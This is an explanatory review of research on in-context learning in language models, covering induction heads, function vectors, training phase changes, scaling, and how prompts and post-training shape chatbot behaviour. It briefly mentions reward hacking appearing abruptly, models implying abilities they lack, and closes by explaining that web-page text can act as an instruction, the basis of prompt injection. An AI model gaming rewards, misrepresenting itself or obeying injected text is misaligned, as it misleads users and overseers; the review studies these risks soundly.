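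When Yin and Steinhardt measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, switching off induction heads had a larger effect than switching off function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights. The gap between the two effects shrank in larger models.

This explains most of the conflict with the 2022 paper, since repeated names and phrases affect the token-loss difference much more than they affect few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues had good evidence that induction heads produce the token-loss difference in small models, which is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's good evidence that function-vector heads produce few-shot accuracy in larger ones.

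Olsson and colleagues had themselves found it odd that, once induction heads had formed, their measure, the token-loss difference, was about 0.4 nats in both a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights. Large models are much better than tiny ones at few-shot tasks, so a measure that is nearly the same for both can't be tracking that ability.

### Do function-vector heads need induction heads first?

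Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

Induction may be a stepping stone, a simple method that a network learns first and later replaces with a better one. Another possibility is that function-vector heads keep doing induction as well, and that their induction score falls only because their attention is spread over more purposes. But function-vector heads with low induction scores were important too, which is hard to explain if the same heads do both jobs. The stepping-stone idea also has trouble explaining why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

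Şahin and colleagues tested the connection by weakening the training signal for induction. They trained a model with a billion weights but ignored its loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted. This model was 66 percent less accurate than a normally trained one at continuing repeated random tokens. Only one of its 128 heads showed a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in the normal model.

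The altered model kept its few-shot ability, averaging 19.5 percent on 34 tasks that call for more than copying from the prompt, against 20.6 percent for the normal model. When none of the demonstrations had the same answer as the test question, the altered model averaged 22.1 percent and the normal one only 15.1 percent, so the normal model had been getting some of its answers right by repeating answers from the prompt. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model, and few-shot accuracy still depended on them.

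A model can therefore develop function vectors without first forming many strong induction heads. Induction may still play a minor role, because the altered model still had some weak induction heads. Both models also did poorly on many of the tasks, although a comparison of models with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, gave models more practice at copying. Early in training, they mixed in many short snippets in which a sequence of 20 random tokens appeared twice in a row. In models with 130 and 500 million weights, this tended to produce slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, but few-shot scores hardly changed. At a billion weights, the model trained only on natural text had the clearest induction heads and did best on a set of simple few-shot tasks.

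Sabry and Belz also switched off the strongest induction heads in each layer. In the billion-weight model trained on natural text, accuracy on the simple tasks fell by 19.5 percent, compared with 4 percent when random heads were switched off. In the model trained with repeated snippets, it fell by only 14.5 percent, perhaps because training on the repeats had created backup heads. They conclude that a network can clearly contain a mechanism without depending on it.

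The 19.5 percent drop seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who found that induction heads hardly matter at this size. But Sabry and Belz selected heads by their induction scores alone and may have switched off some that also carried function vectors, so we can't tell from their result how much induction itself contributes.

### Several circuits at once

The division into two kinds of head is probably too simple. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion weights and found two groups of induction heads. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the Dursley example. Concept induction heads attend to the last token of a longer word, where the network tends to collect the word's meaning, and copy that meaning as a whole.

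The researchers had the models copy or convert lists of words, then switched off one group of attention heads at a time. Without the token heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without the concept heads, it became worse at translation, synonyms and opposites, but its copying was unaffected. The two groups' roles were less clearly separated in the Pythia model.

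When asked to copy whole passages with 32 token heads switched off, Llama 2 7B paraphrased the text, keeping the meaning but changing some of the words and their order. Under the same conditions, Llama 3 8B turned a short piece of Python code into a more compact version of the same program. This suggests that copying involves more than one induction circuit, because with only one the models should have failed.

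Some function-vector heads also work against others. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined candidate heads in three Pythia models. Some, which Wang calls writers, made the right answer more probable, while others, the cancellers, made it less probable. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of rule. A head that worked against the right answer in one task could support it in another, so permanently deleting such heads would not be a safe way to improve a model.

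Ablating (switching off) a whole group of heads may change little even when the group contains strong effects, because those effects can cancel out.

Gibson and colleagues could trace entire circuits because their transformers had only two layers and read Markov chains instead of language. They found four circuits, two of which use the order of the states:

- To predict a chain that was absent from training, the network uses an induction circuit, which finds the earlier occurrences of the current state and counts what followed them.
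- To recognise a chain from training, the network combines information from the whole sequence into one vector that represents the chain. Later parts of the network use this vector to produce the probabilities stored in the weights.

The other two circuits use only how common each state is. The vector in the recognition circuit resembles a function vector, so in this small setting the induction circuit handles new rules and something like a function vector handles familiar ones. Chatbots might divide the work similarly, but that is a guess. Gibson and colleagues showed that a recognition-type circuit can also predict new chains with some designs.

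### Do function vectors hold across formats?

If a function vector represented a task in general, it would work in any prompt format, not only the one it was extracted from. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on 20 other formats, with different labels and punctuation around the words. When the prompts contained no demonstrations, adding the vectors raised average accuracy from about 6 percent to 40 percent. The effect was considerable but weaker than in the original format.

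A bigger change in prompt format can produce a very different function vector for the same relation. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights. They covered seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, using open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles, meaning they had almost nothing in common.

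The researchers also selected a second set of heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. They call the sum of these outputs a concept vector. To compare the two types of vector, they wrote a prompt that first showed pairs of opposites, then English words with French translations, and ended with the word "salty". Left alone, Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate it into French. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability when the researchers added a vector for opposites:

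| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The function vector from the French prompts therefore encoded the language as well as the relation, and the one from the multiple-choice prompts encoded mainly the layout. Concept vectors were more consistent, but their effects were usually smaller, and slight without demonstrations.

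In each of the four models, the five strongest heads for function vectors and the five strongest for concept vectors had no heads in common. Llama and Qwen evidently represent relations in a fairly general form, but the heads that drive their few-shot answers mostly use representations that depend more on the prompt's format. This matters for safety research because a vector that reliably detects or triggers a behaviour in one kind of prompt may fail in another.

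The vectors also work less well on harder tasks. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors for two tasks about sentences such as "I do not call customer service often." Adding a vector for the first task, finding the negating word "not", recovered about 80 to 90 percent of the answers that the models had got right with demonstrations. Only 0 to 50 percent were recovered for the second task, identifying the part of the sentence that "not" applies to.

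Even with ten demonstrations, success at the second task depended heavily on the form of the answer. Qwen3-4B was right 76 percent of the time when it had to write out the affected words, 33 percent when it had to give only the last of them, and never when it had to mark each token with a 0 or a 1. The demonstrations showed the same underlying rule in all three cases. Yanaka and Yamamoto can't tell whether the vectors fail because the answers are several tokens long or because the models haven't learned the rule.

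According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), the vectors also tend to work only when they are taken from the colon just before an answer. The researchers could not get function vectors to work without demonstrations on Google's Gemma 3 models.

### What remains untested

None of these studies examined a frontier model. The largest models from which researchers extracted function vectors had 70 to 72 billion weights, and Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of the two kinds of head included models with up to 7 billion. Ablation requires access to a network's internal calculations, so outside researchers can't ablate a closed model through its chat window or developer interface.

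These findings may not hold for much larger models, because the balance between induction heads and function-vector heads changed substantially between models with 70 million and 7 billion weights. The tasks were also very simple, typically ten pairs of words followed by a request for one more. A chatbot that follows a page of instructions over a long conversation may use the same heads, but these experiments can't show how much of its behaviour depends on them.

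## Why did in-context learning appear, and what did scale contribute?

People often say that in-context learning emerged from scaling. They may mean that nobody trained models to do it, that it appears suddenly during training, or that it grows with model size, and any of these could be true without the others. The difference matters for safety because researchers can study an ability before anyone builds a large model if it also appears in small ones, but they get no warning if it appears suddenly and only in the largest models.

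### Why predicting text rewards using the context

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, but they were hoping for in-context learning. GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, had already shown a weak form of it, answering 4 percent of the factual questions in the Natural Questions test. They built GPT-3 partly to find out how much a larger model would improve, and GPT-3 answered 29.9 percent when given demonstrations.

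Training on text prediction favours in-context learning because many patterns hold only within one document. Suppose, as an invented example, that a 500-token article mentions a councillor with a rare one-token surname ten times. A model that ignores the context might have a loss of 9 nats on each mention. A model that picks up the name from the first mention might have a loss of only 1 nat on each of the other nine. That lowers the total loss by 72 nats, or 0.14 nats per token over the whole article. The weights alone can't supply the right surname, because they are the same for every document and the surname varies between documents.

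Some documents also repeat the same task. A vocabulary list gives one translation after another, and a page of exercises one sum after another, so a model that works out the pattern from the first few lines predicts the rest better. Brown and colleagues describe training as an outer loop in which the model acquires skills, and in-context learning as an inner loop in which it applies those skills to one text.

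Although GPT-3's training rewarded the ability that few-shot prompts test, nobody had to train it on such prompts. This is less true of current models, because developers may mix instructions into the pretraining text, as the Olmo 3 team did.

### Which properties of the data matter

A network can also lower its loss by storing facts in its weights, so something in the data must make the context worth using. Stephanie Chan and colleagues investigated this in 2022 with images instead of text. Their network received eight labelled pictures and then had to label a ninth. It could use a label stored in its weights during training, or match the ninth picture to a similar one among the eight and use that label.

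Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, summarise the results. Three properties made the network rely more on the context and less on its weights:

- Similar items came in clusters, so a kind of picture that appeared once in a sequence tended to appear again.
- Pictures with the same label differed a good deal from each other.
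- The labels did not always mean the same thing.

The network did both well only when the data had a fourth property, a few very common classes and many rare ones. Presumably it could store the common classes, while the rare ones were easier to look up.

Language has all four properties. A surname may appear many times in one article and not at all in the next thousand, writers express the same idea in many ways, "she" refers to different people in different stories, and most words are rare.

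Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, for simplified transformers without feed-forward layers. In their data, common tokens have fixed partners that the weights can store, and rare tokens have none. They prove that the statistics of the data govern the competition between storing partners and looking them up. When several ways of looking up a partner would work, which one the network learns depends on the random starting values of the weights.

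Aoyama and colleagues tested when small transformers trained on text form induction heads. The heads did not form when the model read only 16 tokens at a time, or when only 30 percent of the training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens.

They then varied frequency and reliability separately. Frequency is the share of positions where the current token has already occurred in the passage. Reliability is how often the token that followed it earlier follows it again. One text had 10 percent frequency and 90 percent reliability, and in another these were reversed. Repeated pairs were equally common in both (0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent of tokens), but only the text with high reliability produced induction heads.

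From 60 such models, the researchers estimated how reliable the repeats have to be:

reliability needed ≈ 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The rarer the repeats, the more reliable they must be. At a frequency of 10 percent, they must be about 37 percent reliable, and at 1 percent, about 89 percent.

Ordinary text seems to meet this condition easily. Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7 percent of tokens completed a pair that had already occurred, so both the frequency and the reliability must be at least 31.7 percent. At such frequencies, the reliability the formula requires is at most 24 percent. The comparison is rough because the formula comes from passages of only 64 tokens.

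Repetition alone was not enough for induction heads to form. In artificial text where each token was independent of the one before, no head learned to attend to the right place, even with frequency and reliability both at 90 percent. When frequency and reliability were near the borderline, at 10 and 30 percent, induction heads formed only in text that, like natural language, also had a few common tokens, many rare ones, and groups of tokens that behave alike.

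The variety of tasks in the data matters too. In the Markov chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, a network trained on a few chains memorised them, while one trained on many learned a method that also worked for new chains. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) gave networks Chan's picture task with handwritten characters but reassigned the labels at random in every sequence. Each sequence was in effect a new task, so memorising labels was useless. Within a million training steps, the networks almost always correctly labelled characters they had never seen in training.

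Large and varied training text therefore helps produce in-context learning in models of any size. This is easy to overlook because developers have usually enlarged models and datasets together.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues tracked how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th during training. The difference was below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. In terms of probability, the advantage at the 500th token grew from a factor of at most 1.16 to about 1.5.

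The rise occurred in models of every size with more than one layer, including one with 13 billion weights. For the large models, it came only 1 or 2 percent of the way through training. Induction heads formed during the same period.

The overall loss changed as well. A loss curve normally falls steeply and then flattens, but here it briefly became steeper again, the only time this happened during training. Most new skills, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to visibly change the average loss. Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. They found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain it, and the same change occurred in small models trained only on books.

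The evidence that the change is sudden is much better for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues saved a copy of each small model about every 50 million tokens, and the change took place between 1 and 3 billion. They saved each large model only about 15 times, doubling the step count each time. One of these copies was saved at 2.15 billion tokens, and at most one or two fall inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. With so few copies, a change spread evenly over those 2.5 billion tokens would have looked much the same as a sudden one.

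"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines the phase change partly because harmful behaviour might also arrive abruptly. It gives the example of reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, as a behaviour that can appear this way.

### Predicting when it happens

Other researchers had seen induction heads form after as few as 64 million tokens, so the number of tokens cannot be the only thing that matters. Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing depends on how the developers divide up the training text. The batch size is the number of passages that the training program processes before it updates the weights, and the context size is the number of tokens in each passage. Their law is:

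tokens = e^13.26 × batch^0.63 × context^0.38

The first factor, *e* to the power of 13.26, is about 574,000. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the other two factors are 5.74 and 13.9, which gives about 46 million tokens. For a batch of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, they are 78.8 and 18.1, which gives about 820 million.

| | Small batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per update | 16 | 1,024 |
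| Tokens per passage | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Tokens per update | 16,384 | 2.1 million |
| Predicted tokens until induction heads form | 46 million | 820 million |
| Predicted updates until then | 2,800 | 390 |

With the large batch, the model needs 18 times as much text but only a seventh as many updates. Using more text per update makes each update more useful, but not proportionally. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens needed by 55 percent, and doubling the context size raises it by 30 percent.

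Model size does not appear in the law because it had no significant effect. The models ranged from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and the law's predictions closely matched the observations (correlation 0.986). Aoyama and colleagues trained the models of up to 350 million weights and used saved copies of the open Pythia models for the larger sizes. It is unknown whether the law holds for models hundreds of times larger.

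The law works less well for a different training recipe. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, in passages of 8,192 tokens. For that setting, the law predicts induction heads after about 370 million tokens, but the phase change came after 1 to 3 billion. One reason may be that Aoyama and colleagues derived the law from contexts of at most 2,048 tokens. Another may be that Olsson and colleagues increased the size of the weight updates gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. The law is probably a better guide to how changing the batch or context size affects the timing within one recipe than to exactly when induction heads will form in another.

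More repetition in the training text made the induction heads stronger but did not make them form earlier. Forming them in fewer updates did not always help. With a context of 1,024, the model's final loss fell as the batch grew to 64 passages, then rose with larger batches.

### Why the change is sudden

One explanation is that the parts of an induction circuit are of little use without each other. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer that had to look up an item in a list and give its label. They proved that 19 numbers describe everything training can change in this network. In their experiments, only three became large, one for each of the circuit's two attention steps and one for its output.

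A rough calculation shows why such a circuit might form slowly at first and then suddenly. Suppose each of its three parts has a strength between 0 and 1, and the circuit's effect is the product of the three strengths. If every part has a strength of 0.1, the effect is 0.001, and strengthening one part by 0.1 adds 0.001. If every part has a strength of 0.8, the effect is 0.512, and the same improvement adds 0.064, or 64 times as much. Training changes a weight more when the change would reduce the loss more, so progress starts slowly and then accelerates.

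In this toy network, the three parts always develop in the same order, and the total time grows with the square of the context length, so a list twice as long takes about four times as long to learn from. This seems to contradict the law above, in which a longer context leads to fewer updates. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study and suggest that a longer context has two opposing effects. It makes the right item harder to find, but in ordinary text it also provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs. The first effect appears mostly in toy tasks and the second mostly in training on real text.

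Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give a more precise account of the step in the circuit that copies information from the previous token. They calculated which attention pattern best fits a given amount of training data. With little data, the best pattern spreads attention evenly over the whole text. With more data, attending only to the previous token is better. In ordinary softmax attention, both patterns are stable and anything in between is worse. At about 300 training examples, the best solution therefore jumps from one to the other, and the loss drops sharply. Experiments with trained networks confirmed the jump.

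With linear attention, which leaves out softmax, the loss instead fell quickly but continuously, levelled off, and then declined slowly as the copying pattern became clearer. If this carries over, language models that rely mainly on linear attention should learn to copy less abruptly. The calculation covers only a single layer and compares networks trained on different amounts of data, so it explains why a jump is possible but does not predict when one will occur in a real training run.

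### GPT-3 and its smaller versions

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each. GPT-3 is the largest. They tested them zero-shot, with only an instruction or the bare question, and few-shot, with as many demonstrations as were useful and would fit into the context window. The table gives the difference between the two scores in percentage points, so a positive number means that demonstrations helped:

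| Weights | WebQuestions | TriviaQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | +3.7 | +2.8 | −20.7 |
| 350 million | +9.4 | +8.7 | −13.9 |
| 760 million | +11.6 | +12.5 | +2.8 |
| 1.3 billion | +15.0 | +12.4 | −6.6 |
| 2.7 billion | +16.9 | +11.0 | +11.0 |
| 6.7 billion | +20.0 | +12.9 | +8.8 |
| 13 billion | +25.3 | +15.7 | +8.8 |
| 175 billion | +27.1 | +6.9 | +10.2 |

On WebQuestions, the gap between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy widened with each increase in model size. On TriviaQA, it narrowed again for GPT-3, which already answered 64.3 percent of the questions without demonstrations. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the best ending for a text, demonstrations made almost no difference at the smallest or the largest size. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy, although Brown and colleagues warn that this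 average is not a rigorous measure.

A widening gap in percentage points is also weaker evidence than it looks. On WebQuestions, demonstrations raised the smallest model's score from 1.8 to 5.5 percent and the largest model's from 14.4 to 41.5 percent. Both scores roughly tripled, so the smallest model gained about as much as the largest when the benefit is measured as a ratio.

The LAMBADA results do not depend on how the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy is measured, because demonstrations cut the accuracy of the smallest model from 42.7 to 22.0 percent but raised that of GPT-3 from 76.2 to 86.4 percent. The fill-in-the-blank format of the few-shot prompts evidently disrupted the small models' predictions, while the large models learned to use it. This is good evidence that larger models are better at inferring what a prompt requires.

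All eight models read the same amount of text, so the comparison shows what size adds, but it does not rule out other ways to improve in-context learning. Kapl and colleagues compared three language models with the same number of processing steps per token, the largest with 3 billion weights. One was an ordinary transformer. Another started with four layers and grew to 36 during training by copying some of its own layers. The third was looped: it ran some of its layers twice, and so had fewer weights.

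On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the grown model was about 7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one when the prompt contained eight demonstrations. Both models had the same final size and training text, but the grown one took about 26 percent less computation to train. The looped model also beat the ordinary one, though the difference almost disappeared with eight demonstrations. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at this size, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

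### Do abilities jump as models grow?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities, which they called emergent, are absent from small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Lavie and colleagues point out that the dispute matters because, if abilities appear without any earlier sign, a new model could move into a higher risk class before anyone has prepared for it.

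The argument about scoring is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model has the same chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, the scores look like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token, in nats | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
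| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

If each row is a model ten times as large as the one before, the chance per token improves steadily, but the strict score stays near zero for the first two sizes and then rises sharply. A researcher who tested only those two models would see almost no improvement in the strict score, although the loss would already have fallen by nearly half.

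GPT-3's results fit this picture fairly well. The loss of Brown and colleagues' models fell smoothly as training computation grew, and scores on most tasks also rose smoothly with model size. The rise looks more like a jump on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. With demonstrations, the six smallest models scored between 46.9 and 56.3 percent, where guessing would give about 50. The model with 13 billion weights scored 60.6 percent, and GPT-3 scored 72.9. Accuracy depends only on which of the two answers the model gives the higher probability, so these scores alone can't show whether the probabilities shifted gradually.

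Strict scoring can't explain the phase change during training, however, because the change is visible in the loss, which reflects every small improvement in probability. Aoyama and colleagues also compared several measures on one training run. They gave the model a random sequence twice and checked how well it predicted the second copy. They measured accuracy, which is how often the model ranked the right token first, and the right token's average rank, which also reflects progress further down the list. If the right token moves from last place, the 50,257th, to second, its rank improves but accuracy is still zero. Both measures changed abruptly, though accuracy did so slightly later.

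A sudden jump between two model sizes may well be an effect of how the models are scored, but at least one sudden change during training is real. Even a jump that comes from strict scoring can matter in practice. A computer program with one wrong line often doesn't run, so people who rely on a model to write programs will notice the last few percent of improvement per token much more than the first. Gradual scoring is more useful for warning of coming abilities, and strict scoring is more useful for judging what a model can already do.

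### In-context learning can fade

In small networks, more training can reduce in-context learning. Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported this in 2023, and Kapl and colleagues saw it again in a version of the picture task. In that version, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could answer every training question either from the eight labelled pictures or from its weights.

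Kapl and colleagues tested the network's use of context by giving it characters it had never seen in training, with new labels. They tested its memory with familiar characters that were missing from the eight pictures. Across 40 million training steps, the network's accuracy from context rose early and then gradually declined, while its accuracy from memory improved. The grown and looped networks kept more of their in-context learning than an ordinary network of the same depth, but were worse at answering from memory.

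Similarly, some of Gibson and colleagues' networks could at first predict new Markov chains but lost this ability as they memorised the training chains. In both cases, the network had a fixed set of facts that it could eventually store.

A language model is less likely to lose the ability to learn in context altogether, because its training text keeps introducing names and tasks that it has not stored. It may still start to answer familiar kinds of question from memory and rely less on relevant information in the prompt. A test would miss this change if it used only unfamiliar material, or if the prompt agreed with the model's memory.

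### When the two measures disagree

Kapl and colleagues also tracked both common measures of in-context learning while their language models trained. Few-shot scores on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations each, improved. Over the same period, the token-loss difference fell in all three of the largest models, which means that by that measure they were getting worse at in-context learning.

This happened because the models' predictions of early tokens improved more than their predictions of later ones. A model that has learned more about the world needs less context to predict an ordinary sentence. Suppose a model's loss falls from 3.3 to 2.9 nats at the 50th token and from 2.8 to 2.5 nats at the 500th (invented figures). Both losses have fallen, but the token-loss difference has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.4 nats.

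A larger token-loss difference is not always an advantage. The looped model had a larger difference than the ordinary model partly because it predicted early tokens so badly, and its loss was higher even at the end of the text. The grown model was also worse on early tokens, but it caught up at around the 1,000th token and was better after that, so it did make better use of a long context.

These results don't conflict with the phase change that Olsson and colleagues saw, because Kapl and colleagues mostly saved their models too rarely to capture it. The first saved copies of their largest models come after about 4.7 billion tokens of training. The token-loss difference fell during the long period after the phase change, which Olsson and colleagues had described as flat.

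### What scale added

The token-loss difference also leaves out most of what a larger model gains. Olsson and colleagues found that large models predict tokens better than small ones at every position, but that most of this advantage develops within the first ten tokens of a text. Subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th cancels it out, so the difference was about 0.4 nats regardless of model size.

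The common story therefore holds for few-shot skill but not for the ability to copy from the context. Copying appears abruptly, very early in training and at about the same point in small and large models, so it did not require models the size of GPT-3. The ability to work out a task from demonstrations does improve with size on many tests, usually without a clear threshold, but it also depends on the variety of the training text and the design of the network. A developer can study the abrupt change in a small model, but a small model is a poor substitute for studying the gradual improvement. On LAMBADA, for example, results from the smallest version of GPT-3 would have suggested that demonstrations hurt performance.

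## How do instructions and conversation shape what a chatbot does?

Researchers usually study in-context learning with short lists of examples, often in base models. A deployed chatbot is a post-trained model whose context holds its developer's instructions, a conversation and perhaps some web pages. Its behaviour depends on both its training and its context, and safety researchers need to know which has the stronger effect when they conflict.

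### Making an assistant with a prompt

In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, a prompt was enough to make a base model behave like an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's message. In each conversation, a polite assistant gave a person accurate help. The base model continued the pattern, so it answered the real user much as the invented assistant would have.

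Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning, and it contained no example of the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. Larger prompted models, up to 52 billion weights, did better on about 200 comparisons between a better and a worse reply, covering helpfulness, honesty and harm. Large models evidently inferred a general character from the examples and applied it to requests the examples didn't cover. With the prompt, the smaller models wrote worse computer code, but the two largest wrote better code.

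The prompt took up more than half of these models' context window. To free the space, Askell and colleagues trained the models to make the same predictions without the prompt as they had made with it, a method they call context distillation. This differs from training on the prompt's text. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model trained on that list doesn't start its next text with 64, although it may continue the list if someone begins it. When people compared replies, they preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53 percent of the time, so most of what the prompt did could move into the weights.

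Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have serious limits. A prompted model imitates a character who seems honest, which is different from being honest about itself. It might imply that it can book a flight, for example, because a helpful person in its training data could.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) got similar results from a much shorter prompt containing a general instruction and three carefully styled examples. On a set of 1,000 requests, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt did as well as the post-trained versions, or slightly better.

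Lin and colleagues measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had a post-trained model write a reply, then gave the base model the same text up to each position and checked how it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice in 77.7 percent of cases and among its top three in 92.2 percent. The differences were mostly in words of style and caution, such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dog breeds, usually stayed the same. They concluded that post-training mainly teaches a model to write in the style of an assistant, and that its knowledge comes from pretraining.

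The high agreement is partly a product of the method. At every position, the base model was given the post-trained model's reply so far, which is itself a strong prompt. An ordinary base model answered fluently after the words "Thank you for asking! The", and agreement between the two models rose as replies went on. A few tokens can also determine the rest of a reply. If one model begins with "I cannot" and the other with "Here is", this method may count only one or two differences, even though one reply refuses the request and the other fulfils it.

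*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) avoids the first problem by letting base models write whole answers. When the prompt included a post-trained model's answers to similar questions, base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral wrote answers that overlapped substantially with the post-trained model's own.

All these comparisons involve models from 2023 or earlier. Companies now use far more reinforcement learning, and pretraining text now includes much more assistant-like writing, as it did for Olmo 3. A base model from 2026 that acts as an assistant after a short prompt may have learned that behaviour from this text.

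### What post-training adds

Example conversations teach a model to imitate existing replies, whereas reinforcement learning can lead it to methods that appear in no example. Askell and colleagues doubted that a prompt could lead a model to such methods, since the model might only blend things it had seen in training. For instance, a 2021 base model would be unlikely to produce long written reasoning like that of gpt-oss from three examples in a prompt.

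Pretraining still influences a model after post-training, however. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) discusses tasks that apply familiar logic under unusual assumptions, such as addition in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written 12. Instruction-tuned models, trained on requests and good replies, struggled with these tasks, which suggests they still relied on what was common in their pretraining text.

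One might also expect a model trained to follow instructions to believe more of what its context says. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, tested this on three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Each prompt contained a false statement, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and the researchers checked whether the model repeated it or gave the true answer from its weights. In one version the false statement was a single sentence. In the other it was a short passage that described Messi's career as a professional basketball player. The table shows how often each model went along with the false statement:

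| Model | Single sentence, base | Single sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made the models much more resistant to bare assertions but hardly changed how they responded to coherent passages. This gives limited protection to a chatbot that searches the web, where false information often comes with plausible detail.

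Pandere and colleagues also looked for the attention heads behind these answers. Mostly the same heads mattered before and after tuning. When they switched off the five heads that pushed answers most strongly towards the context, base Gemma followed the false sentence 83 percentage points less often, base Qwen 41 points and base Llama 31. Switching off random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. Tuning had changed how strongly existing heads acted without building a new circuit. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about three training methods that make models stick more closely to a supplied text.

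Whether an instruction-tuned model relies more on stored knowledge or on the text it is given depends on its training data. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) argues that ordinary instruction tuning encourages models to rely on stored knowledge, because most examples pair a question with an answer without a source. When the researchers placed a relevant document before each answer during training, the model learned to base its answers on the document.

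*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) followed four models through several stages of post-training. Training on example replies made all four sensitive to the same features of a document, such as how many words it shares with the question. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then often reversed this. But it had a presumably unintended effect on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, which became even more sensitive to shared words, apparently because the preferred answers in its training data differed from the rejected ones in that respect.

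*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that most base models went along with contradictory statements at least as often as their tuned versions, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed with the context 18.1 percent more than its base model. A safety team therefore can't assume that a new round of post-training has made its model more or less likely to accept such statements, and would need to test it again with both short claims and detailed passages.

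### Instructions have no built-in rank

A developer might instruct a chatbot to answer only in English, and a user might then ask it to summarise a web page. The instructions, the request and the page enter the network as one sequence of tokens. Each attention head computes queries, keys and values by applying its own weights to every token, whatever the token's source. The mask stops a position from using later tokens, but no comparable mechanism stops a sentence on the web page from acting as an instruction.

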